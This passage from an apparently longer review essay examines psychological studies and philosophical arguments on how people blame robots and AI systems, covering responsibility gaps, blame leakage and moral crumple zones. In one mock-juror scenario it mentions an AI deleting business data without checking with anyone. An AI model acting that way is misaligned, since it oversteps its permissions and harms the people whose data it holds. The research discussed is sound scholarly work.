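| Gall and Stanton | Pictures of men, compared with machines | Voice and greeting | Lower for one-star teammates only |

The experiments that came closest to changing only the machine's appearance found no reliable difference in blame between machines. Those that found a difference also changed how the machine spoke, how competent or autonomous it seemed, or what kind of thing it was, and the direction of the difference varied across them.

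Most of these studies, including Malle and Scheutz's and the one with Chip, were too small to detect a modest effect, so they don't prove that the body has none. The body alone probably has a small effect or none in the situations researchers have tried, which rarely included a real robot doing real harm.

### A robot that says it is ashamed

*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) allows a rare comparison between a filmed robot and a live one, which helps show how far results from video apply in person. It does not test the effect of a robot's body, because it used NAO throughout and varied only whether the robot showed emotion.

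NAO told participants the story of the runaway mine train as if it had been there, and asked what they would have done. It then said that it had not thrown the switch and that four miners had died. Lee and colleagues chose this ending because people tend to expect a robot to sacrifice one person to save several. In the plain version, NAO only reported the outcome. In the emotional version, it said it felt guilty and ashamed as it looked down and its eyes glowed blue. In the first study, 108 Americans watched this on video, and 106 Dutch people did so in the second. In the third, another 106 people in the Netherlands sat alone with the robot in a laboratory while researchers operated it from another room. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much blame and how much punishment NAO deserved for the deaths.

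Lee and colleagues conclude that people online were willing to punish the robot but not to blame it, and that people in the laboratory were willing to do neither. The averages from the online studies don't show this:

| | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| American video study | 3.13 | 2.64 |
| Dutch video study | 2.59 | 2.18 |

Ratings of blame and punishment are both low, and blame is higher each time. The "willing to punish" conclusion comes from a different analysis, which tested whether people's ratings of NAO's agency and ability to feel predicted their answers. Online, those ratings predicted punishment (p = .004 and .049) but not blame (p = .07 and .30). In the laboratory they predicted neither (p = .74 for punishment and .79 for blame). "Willing to punish" therefore means that punishment depended on how much agency and feeling people attributed to the robot. Even the contrast with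 blame is shaky, because in the American study the ratings also predicted blame once the analysis included whether participants would have thrown the switch themselves.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people punish a robot because it seems unable to feel. Their own figures mostly point the other way. In the fuller analysis of the American study, people who saw more feeling in NAO wanted to punish it more, other things being equal. In the matching Dutch analysis, the effect of perceived feeling on punishment was:

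1.93 − 0.36 × perceived agency

The link between perceived feeling and punishment stays positive until agency reaches about 5.4 out of 7. Average agency ratings were below that for both the plain robot (3.87) and the emotional one (5.04). So at typical ratings, seeing more feeling went with more punishment, much as it went with more responsibility in Kawai and colleagues' money game.

NAO's show of emotion raised its perceived agency by more than a point in all three studies, without any change to its body, but perceived agency did not predict blame in any of them. This counts against the idea that perceived agency drives blame. In the laboratory, participants who became angrier or more disgusted during the session blamed the robot more (correlations of 0.26 and 0.35), as one would expect if blame starts from a reaction to the event.

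Lee and colleagues suggest that a robot in the room is judged differently because people who have met the experimenters feel less free to be harsh than anonymous people online. The participants also differed in their own moral choices. About 67% of those in the laboratory said they would have thrown the switch, against 35% and 25% online, so the robot's presence was not the only thing that changed. The story may also have been harder to believe in person. Somebody watching a video can accept that NAO once inspected rails in a coal mine, but somebody sitting across from a robot the size of a toddler may find that silly.

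The students who met Robovie in person did hold it accountable, but it had just cost them $20. So whether the robot has really done something may matter more than whether it is in the room. If so, responses to stories and pictures are a reasonable guide to how people judge a robot they have heard about, but a poor guide to how its victims would judge it.

### Impressions that hold together on a screen

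Banks found another difference between meeting a robot on a screen and meeting one in person in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*. "Zero-history HRI" means a first meeting between a human and a robot. Banks proposed that in such a meeting people form one quick impression of the robot and use it to judge whether the robot has a mind, can act morally, can feel pain and deserves trust. If so, a body that makes a robot seem cleverer might also make it seem more of a moral agent, and so easier to blame.

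In the first study, 422 Americans read a statement that a robot either had or lacked one of these qualities, then watched a video of a human-sized humanoid called Ray introducing itself. The four ratings rose and fell together, and which quality the statement mentioned made no significant difference, though the result was close to significant (p = .058). In the second study, with 400 people, the ratings again rose and fell together, both for Ray and for a woman who copied its script and manner.

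The third study repeated the second with 42 students who met Ray or the woman in person. For the robot, none of the four ratings was significantly related to any other. Ray's hissing air-powered joints and darting eyes unsettled some students, and Banks suggests that this may have made them think harder about what they were looking at. Banks also warns that text, photographs and video may leave out cues that matter in real encounters.

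That warning is sensible, but the third study supports it only weakly. If about half of the 42 students met the robot, a correlation in that group would have to reach roughly 0.43 to be significant, and some of the online correlations were as low as 0.24. Several of them would probably not have been significant in a group that small, even if the underlying relationships were the same. The students also differed from the online samples in more than how they met Ray, since most studied information science and half identified as Asian.

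*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, which pools studies comparing artificial partners with human ones, found that people rated the artificial partners as less competent, and that the gap was wider face to face than through a computer. When the two partners looked alike, the gap was not significant. Appearance and setting can therefore both affect what people think of a machine, although this evidence is not about blame. A study that varies only one of them may miss how their effects combine.

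### Does doing harm change the mind people see?

The argument that a human-like body affects blame assumes that people first see a mind in a robot and then blame it. But a harmful act might itself change how much mind they see, and psychologists have made opposite predictions about how. According to *moral typecasting theory*, people sort those involved in a moral event into a doer, who must be able to plan, and a receiver, who must be able to feel. A robot that attacks someone is a doer, so people should see more agency in it. Research on *dehumanisation* (denying others full human qualities) suggests that people see less of a mind in wrongdoers, so they should see less agency in the robot.

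Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, tested this in three experiments about a robot and an elderly man:

- In a written story, the robot either attacked the man after he tripped or failed to support him. The 125 readers saw less agency (p = .011) and less consciousness in the attacker.
- In still pictures, the robot attacked him with a club, reached out to help or did nothing. The 112 viewers saw about the same agency in all three, but credited the helper with more ability to feel (3.39 out of 7) than the attacker (2.67) or the inactive robot (2.42).
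- In an animation, a robot or a human either kicked the man in the back or ran to kneel beside him as he fell. The 129 viewers saw less agency, less experience and less consciousness in the kicker, whether it was a robot or a human.

Swiderska and Küster conclude that harmful robots are dehumanised much as harmful people are. But in their pictures, the attacker seemed no less able to feel than the robot that did nothing. Perhaps helping made a robot seem to have more of a mind, while attacking did not make it seem to have less. The animation can't settle this because it had no inactive figure for comparison. Their agency scale also included whether the robot understood right from wrong, and an attacker would naturally score badly on that, however good it seemed at planning. This may be why the attacking care robot was rated lower in agency, while NAO was rated higher when it appeared to throw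 the toy giraffe away on purpose.

The experiments show that a robot's conduct can change the mind people see in it. They don't show that blaming the robot does, because they measured how wrong the act was and not how much blame the robot deserved. Unless a study measures perceived mind before the harm, as Dawtry and Callan's military study did, we can't tell whether a low mind score led to low blame or resulted from the harm. Stuart and Kneer found less blame for a robot when its pollution made people ill, and a loss of perceived mind might help to explain this too, though they favour a different explanation.

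The attack seemed much more deliberate in a picture or animation than in writing. On a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), the written attack scored 2.86, the attack in the picture 5.89 and the animated kick 6.30, an average that includes the human kicker. Viewers rated the animated robot's behaviour about as intentional and as wrong as the human's. The comparison between formats is rough because the participants and stories differed between experiments, but it suggests that people who watch a video of the Urumqi kick may see intent much more readily than people who read about it.

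People also attribute more mind to a robot when it is visibly injured. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) showed 253 people a human or robotic figure facing either a taser or a flower. They attributed more mind to the figure when its face had a burn, whether it was human or robotic. Whether the other party meant well or badly made no significant difference. So in a study of accidents, visible damage alone might make a robot seem to have more of a mind.

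### An experiment that could settle it

None of the studies in the table combines a real change of body, a serious harm, fixed autonomy and enough robots. An experiment that did so would start with an act that every robot can perform. A wheeled box can't kick, but it and a humanoid can both swing an arm into somebody's chest. Researchers could film an actor striking the blow and animate different bodies over the same movement. They would keep the speed, sound and voice the same and leave every robot undamaged.

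Researchers would also tell half the participants that the robot chose its own movements and the other half that an operator was steering it, so that its body could not affect blame merely by making it look autonomous. A second film, in which the robot stands by while someone comes to harm, would test whether people hold a human-like robot to a different standard.

A study needs several robots at each level of human-likeness, because any single robot has quirks, such as a sinister face. Suppose the blame that robots at the same level attract has a standard deviation of 0.2, measured against the spread between participants. With one robot at each of two levels, these quirks would typically shift the comparison by about 0.2 × √2 = 0.28, however many people took part. That is more than the average difference of 0.25 that Scheutz and Malle found between robots and humans. With 16 robots at each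 level, the shift falls to about 0.07. The robots should also vary separately in body, face and surface, since Phillips and Malle's work suggests that these affect different judgments.

Detecting an effect half the size of that robot–human difference would also take about 1,000 people at each level, even if the quirks averaged out completely.

Participants would rate the robot, the operator, the deployer and the manufacturer on separate scales, with separate questions about who caused the harm, who is to blame and who should be punished. The choice of scale can change the results. According to Scimex's summary of Joo's work, *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human*, people who saw more mind in an AI blamed the company less when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party independently. Some participants should rate the robot's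 mind before the blow and others should skip those questions, in case being asked about a robot's feelings makes people more willing to blame it.

A smaller live version would test whether the film results are reliable. Researchers can't let a robot injure people, but they could let it cost participants money, as Robovie did, or break something of theirs and then replace it. Using one machine with several interchangeable coverings, like Chip's, would keep the movements the same. If live and filmed robots produced the same pattern of blame for minor losses, it would be more reasonable to rely on film for injuries.

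## Does blaming the robot take blame away from people?

Blaming a robot may do little harm in itself, since a robot can't pay damages and, as far as anyone knows, doesn't suffer from being blamed. It would matter much more if the operator, the park or the manufacturer were held less responsible as a result.

"Responsibility gap" refers to two different problems. Philosophers ask whether some machines cause harm for which no person *deserves* blame, while psychologists ask whether people who do deserve blame escape it because everyone blames the machine. The Urumqi kick could involve only the second problem. If a staff member triggered the kick with a handheld controller, that person is the obvious one to hold responsible, but a viewer who thinks the robot chose to kick may never ask who had the controller.

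### Machines that nobody controls

The philosophical argument goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Its steps are roughly these:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between different courses of action.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for it in normal use. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers for the fault.
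3. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it works, in response to surroundings that the manufacturer never saw. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Such a machine has to make mistakes, because it learns by trial and error. A mistake is therefore not a defect that the manufacturer should have removed.
5. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast or has more information than the person watching.
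6. So nobody had enough control over some of its harmful actions, and it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible for them.

Matthias thinks these machines are too useful to give up, so society will need moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

One of Matthias's examples is similar to the Urumqi case. AIBO was a robot dog that Sony sold as a toy and a substitute pet. Matthias imagines an advanced version that can adjust its walk, finds that galloping saves battery power, and injures a small child by running into him. Sony didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. Matthias asks whether anybody can justly be held responsible.

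The weakest step is the first, because it leaves open what a person has to control. Sony would not have controlled that particular gallop, but it would have controlled how heavy the robot was, how fast it could run and whether it went on learning in homes with children. Matthias concedes something like this in a footnote, saying that a company could be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without advertising their dangers, but he treats it as a different point. On the path model it is much the same point, since blame for an unintended harm requires only an obligation and a capacity to prevent it. A gap remains where nobody could reasonably have guarded against that kind of harm, but such cases look a lot like ordinary accidents. Matthias says that if a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle down a hole in a sandstorm, we blame nobody and share the cost.

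Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that knowingly bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow argues that the programmers aren't responsible because they built the machine to make its own decisions, and that the officer who sent the aircraft out isn't responsible because the officer had no control over what it chose to do. The machine did make the choice, but he argues that it can't be held responsible because it can't be punished.

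Sparrow's argument against using such weapons rests on two principles. The first is that when an agent acts on its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. The second is that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow accepts that occasionally no culprit can be found, but he objects to weapons for which this would be normal.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer machines than its title suggests. He is writing about future weapons with something like beliefs and values, and he says today's "fire and forget" missiles raise no new ethical question. He also accepts that requiring a human to approve each attack avoids the problem for now, though he expects armies to drop the requirement as battles speed up. A fairground humanoid that performs a stored routine or runs by remote control is far from meeting his definition of an autonomous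 agent. Neither he nor Matthias gives any weight to a machine's appearance.

### Wanting somebody to punish

The philosopher John Danaher describes a narrower problem that he calls the *retribution gap*. When people see a wrong, they want whoever deserves it to suffer. As robots cause more harm, people will direct that desire at the robots or at those who made and used them. But a robot doesn't understand what it has done, so it isn't a fit target, and the people around it may not have done anything bad enough to deserve punishment. The desire then goes unsatisfied, or people direct it at a scapegoat.

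This argument depends on how people actually react to harm as well as on who deserves punishment, and the evidence about how people react is mixed. For example, people who watched the robot NAO describe letting four miners die thought it deserved little punishment. But nobody had really died, and Danaher claims that people look for someone to punish, not necessarily the robot.

In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), Danaher calls Sparrow's paper the classic statement of the wider argument. Several philosophers have tried to answer it:

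- Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already solves the problem. Armies are used to spreading responsibility for one soldier's act among those who gave the orders.
- Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible, and suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do.
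- Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no gap at all. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of machine.

Schulzke's reply seems the strongest because it rejects the principle that an agent's autonomy clears everyone else of blame. We don't accept that principle for people. If an officer arms a soldier knowing that he is likely to murder a prisoner, and the soldier does so, the officer is still to blame even though the soldier is an autonomous agent.

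The blank cheque, in which a general volunteers in advance to answer for the robots' acts, works less well for assigning blame. Volunteering makes it fairer to discipline or sue him, but it doesn't put him at fault. Tigard's reply depends on what people mean by holding a machine responsible. If they mean only that the machine needs correcting, holding it responsible is easy enough, but it won't satisfy a grieving family that wants a culprit.

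Another handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, claims that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap need not be a problem. The second claim seems right for accidents that nobody could have foreseen. It is much harder to accept if companies can choose how unpredictable their machines are, because a company could then escape blame by building a machine it understands less well.

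### Tony, who plays the guitar

The philosophers' question is about what people deserve, so no survey can settle it. Researchers can measure whether people blame humans less when they blame a machine more. The main experiments can show whether blame shifts from people to machines, but they used software and a self-driving car, so they can't show directly whether a human-like body would shift it.

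Three studies in Joo's paper are the best-known evidence that blame does move from people to the machine. In the first, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as an AI that showed violent videos to children. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average the AI got 7.8%, the programmer 40.5%, the company 34.8% and the government 16.9%. Each extra point of mind that people saw in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, went with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 points less for the company.

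The third study was an experiment. Its 101 participants read about a video service whose AI had let a three-year-old watch a cartoon woman die in an escalator. The story gave each human party a role: a company called Videy planned and funded the AI, a programmer called Hana built it, and a management team made the final decisions on which videos were safe. For half the participants the AI was called Tony, had "situational awareness", could make intentional decisions and was a fun-loving guy who played the guitar. The others read about an AI or an algorithm with no such description. Participants again divided 100%:

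| | Plain AI | "Tony" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The AI's share of the blame rose (p = .04) and the company's fell (p = .045). Joo calls this shift of blame from one party to another *moral scapegoating* and warns that companies could exploit it.

Both p values are one-tailed, so they count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give about .08 and .09. A one-tailed test is reasonable for the AI, since Joo predicted that its share would rise. It is harder to justify for the company, because Joo left open which human party would benefit, though the first study suggested it would be the company.

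The fixed total also made some of the company's loss unavoidable. If Tony's extra 4.4 points had come from the other parties in proportion to their size, the company would have dropped from 29.5% to:

29.5 × (100 − 10.2) ÷ (100 − 5.8) ≈ 28.1%

The company's share actually fell to 23.2%, which leaves about five points of the drop unexplained. Not all of those points went to Tony, who gained less than the company lost. The programmer's share rose by 2.8 points. The unexplained part of the drop may be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, the published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in the company's share to a one-point rise.

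The second study avoids the arithmetic by having its 163 participants rate each party's fault separately, from 1 ("not at all") to 7. Its more human AI was Tay, who hikes and drinks coffee, or a similar character. The last two columns of the table below, which are not Joo's, convert the average ratings into shares of 100% by subtracting 1 from each rating, so that "not at all" counts as zero, and dividing by the total.

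| | Rating, plain AI | Rating, AI with biography | Share, plain AI | Share, AI with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 27.2% | 25.7% |

All four ratings went up, but the AI's went up most, so every human party's share of the blame went down. A reader who saw only the shares would wrongly conclude that the AI had taken blame from the company.

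The rise in the company's blame ratings wasn't significant (p = .08). The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, so any real fall was probably tiny. The ratings were also well above the bottom of the scale, so they could have dropped. In Dawtry and Callan's factory stories, too, the robot got more blame but the safety manager's blame didn't change.

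Joo suggests that people using separate scales may find it harder to tell the parties' roles apart. That is possible, particularly because the stories in the second study mentioned only the AI as an active party. Nobody has yet tested the Tony story, which has more characters, on separate scales. Until somebody does, the most natural reading is that a human-seeming AI draws some extra blame and the percentage format makes it look as if someone else is blamed less.

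In *May robots be held responsible for service failure and recovery?*, customers held a firm less responsible when its agent was more human-like, which fits the scapegoat idea. They were judging service failures, not injuries, but the experiments are more relevant than Tony to how a robot's body affects blame.

### People who blame the machine and its maker

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) gives more reason to doubt that blaming a machine takes blame away from people. Across three studies, 1,153 people read about an AI that made a harmful decision. In one story, it rejected a woman for a programming job. In others, it classed her as a non-urgent hospital patient, and after an eight-hour wait she either got some medicine or died of a heart attack. Participants rated how much they blamed the AI, its developer, and the firm or hospital that deployed it on separate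 scales from 0 to 6, and explained their answers in their own words.

Lima and colleagues sorted the explanations by hand and compared the ratings of people who had reasoned differently. They held the details of the story constant, and one explanation could fall into several groups. Three groups matter here:

- People who said that the machine was to blame, or stressed that it had made the decision, gave the AI 1.77 points more than others did. They also gave the developer 0.33 points *more*, and the deployer about the same.
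- People who rejected the idea of blaming software gave the AI 1.36 points less. They gave the developer slightly less too, though that difference was only marginally significant.
- People who stressed that the AI was only following its programming gave it 1.02 points less and the developer 0.51 points more.

The first two groups show no sign of scapegoating. If anything, people who blamed the machine more also tended to blame its maker more. Lima and colleagues suggest that some people may hardly distinguish an AI from its developer, and that others may blame the developer as they would blame a boss for an employee's actions. Another possibility is that some people give everybody high ratings. The study can't rule this out because nobody was randomly assigned to blame the machine.

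In the third group, blame does shift: when people think of the machine as carrying out someone's instructions, they blame it less and put some of the blame on whoever wrote them. So the shift may depend on how people see the robot's relationship to the humans behind it. Someone who sees a humanoid as a junior employee can blame both it and the company, while someone who sees it as a tool can blame only the person behind it. A human-like body might well encourage people to see the robot as an employee, but nobody has tested that.

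Blame for the AI also depended far less on what had happened than blame for the humans did. When the AI gave Taylor's sex or race as the reason for its decision, people blamed the developer more, but not the AI. When Taylor died, blame rose most for the deployer. The details of the story and people's justifications for their view of the machine together explained about 44% of the variation in blame ratings for the AI, but only 11% for the developer and 8% for the deployer. The details alone explained about 3% for the AI. People seem to decide first whether a machine can be blamed at all, and those who decide it can't don't change their minds when it does something worse.

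### Taking the AI off the list

A jury can't assign fault to a machine, and the mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how people reassign the machine's share. Participants first divided the fault in two of the four scenarios among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI couldn't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide all of the fault among the other three.

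Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. Participants faulted the AI in 40% and 37% of answers to the two scenarios that made the deployer one of the causes, and in 16% and 10% of answers to the two where the deployer played no causal part. So people were more likely to blame the AI when its deployer was also open to blame. One participant's answer did fit scapegoating: it gave an AI 65% fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first" and put no separate blame on the company behind it. Another participant gave the AI 35% fault for the same deletion but said that it could only delete files if the deployer's settings allowed it.

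Three participants happened to start from exactly the same split in a story about a leaked manuscript. They gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows two ways of reassigning the AI's 15%, and what the three participants actually did:

| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer takes all the AI's fault | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% |
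| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The second row divides each original share by 0.85, because the humans and the company originally had 85% of the fault. The first participant treated the AI's fault as the deployer's. The second divided it in proportion to the original shares, explaining that the people and the company involved should share the responsibility. The third gave the victim 15 more points and the user 10 more, but gave the deployer 10 fewer, even though it was the deployer's AI that had been removed from the list. If the manuscript's author had lost $100,000 and the law cut compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the extra 15 points would cost the author $15,000.

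Nguyen and colleagues call this *blame leakage*. If the deployer is expected to take on all the AI's fault, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed an AI (73%). The extra fault went to the user in 31 of those answers, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. If the other parties' shares are instead expected to rise in proportion, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This count excludes two answers that had given the AI all the fault, because the other parties had no shares to scale up. The researchers ignored shifts small enough to be due to rounding.

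The gap between 73% and 27% comes from the same kind of arithmetic as in Joo's percentages. Anyone who scales up the remaining shares counts as leaking on the first measure, even though their view of how the human parties compare hasn't changed. The fairer measure depends on what one thinks the AI was. If it was the deployer's instrument, its fault belongs to the deployer and 73% is the relevant figure. Scaling up is reasonable if the AI was more like a culprit who has vanished, and the worrying cases are then the 27%. Those 26 answers are about 7% of all the answers in the study, since most people never blamed the AI.

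Some of the leakage might also come from people changing their minds. Reconsidering a story can make a victim's carelessness look worse, whether or not the AI can still be blamed. Every participant learned that the AI couldn't be at fault, so no group divided the fault a second time with the AI still an option.

The experiment also gives evidence on whether seeing a mind in a machine leads people to blame it. At the end, participants rated how much the AI systems they used in daily life could plan, control themselves and feel. These ratings barely predicted how much fault they had given the AI (a correlation of 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, neither clearly different from zero). In Joo's first study, the matching correlations were 0.36 and 0.39. Joo asked about the AI in the story, so, as with the giraffe videos, people may have blamed first and seen a mind afterwards. Nguyen and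 colleagues asked about different systems from the one participants had judged, so their correlations could easily be too low. About two-thirds of their participants also gave zero for both questions about feeling, which left little variation in those ratings to predict blame.

### Blaming the machine for one's own mistakes

In all these studies, people judged strangers. They may be more tempted to blame a machine when they would otherwise have to blame themselves, such as when they operate a robot that has just hurt someone. Dong and Bocian (2023) tested this in three experiments with 1,259 people in total, reported in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*.

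In the first, 391 Americans imagined that they, or somebody called Alex, owned a self-driving Tesla and had chosen its "Assertive" driving style. The car kept its speed at a junction and hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50, people gave themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0. They also rated the car's ability to sense and plan slightly higher when it was their own (3.9 against 3.5 out of 7). The car was the same in both versions, so people seem to adjust how much mind they see in a machine to suit the person they are judging. The effects were small, but both groups judged that the owner had done badly.

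The second experiment used Delphi, an AI that gives verdicts on moral questions. Its 587 participants imagined themselves or somebody called Riley dividing $10 with a stranger. In the selfish versions, the person kept $8 after asking Delphi whether that was ethical. The same scale gave these averages:

| | Judging oneself | Judging Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi had said it was ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
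| Delphi had said it was unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People judged themselves less harshly than they judged Riley only when the AI had approved of the selfish split. When it had disapproved, they judged themselves more harshly, which Dong and Bocian had not expected. Dong and Bocian conclude that people excuse themselves when they can pass some of the responsibility to the AI.

The experiment doesn't quite show that people shifted blame to Delphi, because participants never rated how responsible it was. Its approval might have reassured them that the split was normal, which would make them feel better without making them blame Delphi. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so advice from a friend might have the same effect.

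The third experiment compared a person who consulted Delphi with one who decided alone. Its 281 participants judged either a man, Thomas, or a woman, Julia, who kept $8. When Delphi approved, participants were more lenient toward someone of their own sex (−0.5) than toward someone of the other sex (−7.6). When the person decided alone, there was little difference (−9.9 against −8.6). The interaction was significant, but only weakly (p = .03).

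The experiments suggest that a machine's involvement makes it slightly easier for people to make excuses, mostly for themselves and those they identify with. This doesn't mean that the public excuses a company because its robot has a face. But these excuses may still distort what the public hears after an accident, since the operator and the deployer are usually the first to explain what happened and have the most to gain from saying the robot acted on its own.

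## When the nearest human takes the blame

An operator may benefit from saying that the robot acted on its own, but the manufacturer often benefits from saying that the robot worked properly and the operator made a mistake, because that makes its product look safer. If people accept the manufacturer's version too readily, the result is the reverse of a responsibility gap, because they blame a person who had little power to prevent the harm and overlook others who had more.

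The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this outcome. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly take the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

On her account, the trouble starts when organisations have a machine do most of the job while an operator watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Designers and managers then control much of what happens, since they decide what the machine does, what the operator's screen shows and how much training the operator gets. But formal responsibility stays with the operator. American aviation rules, for instance, have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer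 does.

### The pilots of Flight 447

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus's computers normally prevent any movement that would *stall* the plane, which happens when the wings meet the air too steeply to hold it up. Over the ocean, ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots had to take over without the usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and a synthetic voice announced a stall.

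The remedy for a stall is to point the nose down, and the pilots had enough height and time to do it. But the plane responded to only one pilot's control stick at a time, and neither pilot could feel what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The stall warning made things worse. Once the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

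The French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback the plane gave the crew, their training and their responses. American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks the way autopilots are certified also pushes blame toward the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilots can officially have failed. But people who mostly monitor a machine lose skill and attention, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses.

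Elish accepts that the pilots should have known how to recover, but she objects that they took most of the blame for a failure that other people had helped to cause. In the path model, the mistake would be to overestimate the operator's capacity to prevent the harm. Her evidence, though, is mainly press coverage and official reports, which show what people read but not how they divided the blame.

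A crumple zone can also exist without a responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense. Another of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Early news stories attributed the accident to human error. But managers had ignored recurring filter problems, and the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in a crucial tank. Several people outside the control room therefore deserved blame for ordinary reasons.

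Elish expects crumple zones mostly in the days after a highly publicised accident. The technicians who ran the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, largely escaped blame after a software error made it give patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. They could tell that it had malfunctioned only when patients felt pain, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. The Urumqi kick, by contrast, was highly publicised, and the boy's parents and an amusement-park manager were soon talking about staff with remote controls.

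### The wrong key in Shenzhen

A much smaller accident shows how quickly an operator can be blamed in the official explanation. On 17 November 2016, a robot ran into a glass stand at the China Hi-Tech Fair in Shenzhen, and the broken glass cut a visitor, who needed stitches. The Beijing firm Evolver made the 25 kg robot, called Fabo in English and Xiaopang ("Little Chubby") in Chinese, to teach and entertain children. According to Sixth Tone's *Robot Goes Rogue at Shenzhen Fair, Injures Bystander* (2016), its operator worked for another exhibitor, Spreadview Century, which supplied Evolver with small projectors.

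The next day, the organisers said that the employee had pressed "forward" instead of "reverse", according to China Daily's *Robot attacks visitor during demonstration* (2016). Evolver also blamed the operator. 人民日报 (People's Daily)'s *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026), which revisits the case, reports that the company denied any fault in the robot's quality. Evolver said that the robot's face cover had been open, which switched off the obstacle sensors, and that the staff had then failed to stop the robot in time.

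A Spreadview employee gave Sixth Tone a more sympathetic version, saying the staffer had tried to pick the robot up, found it too heavy and accidentally hit the wrong button. The robot couldn't avoid the stand because its automatic mode was off.

Much of this fits Elish's concept. The organisers and Evolver both named the nearest human as the cause, and Evolver declared its product sound. But Evolver's own explanation raises a question about the design. The company had built a heavy machine for use around children that could still drive with its obstacle sensors off, so one wrong key was enough to send it through a glass wall. Perhaps Evolver could have made the robot stay still or move very slowly whenever the cover was open. Leng Xiaokun, who headed another robotics firm, said manufacturers should spare no expense to prevent such accidents, even when the operator makes a mistake.

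The concept fits less well in other respects. Elish writes about people with limited control over an automated system, but in Shenzhen the automation was off and the robot moved as the operator's key press directed. The operator was more like a driver who presses the accelerator instead of the brake. Evolver, not the operator, reported paying the victim compensation. The press also did little to protect the robot's reputation. China Daily's headline had the robot "attacking" a visitor, and Sixth Tone called Fabo "the aggressor" in an article that also explained the human error. It would probably be fair to blame the operator for the slip and Evolver for a design in which a slip could hurt somebody.

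Public records don't settle how to divide the blame either. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 217* lists the main cause as "Human", a machine-assigned label, but names only Evolver as the alleged developer and deployer. It doesn't list Spreadview, whose employee had the controls, among the parties.

### In, on and out of the loop

Cases like these can't show how much the public allows for an operator's limited control. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments that bear on this, with 780 participants in total. Participants read about a hospital whose AI system, Astra, sorts patients by urgency. Astra misclassifies a patient, who dies a preventable death. Participants then rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

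The first experiment, with 260 people, compared three arrangements that are common in debates about regulating AI:

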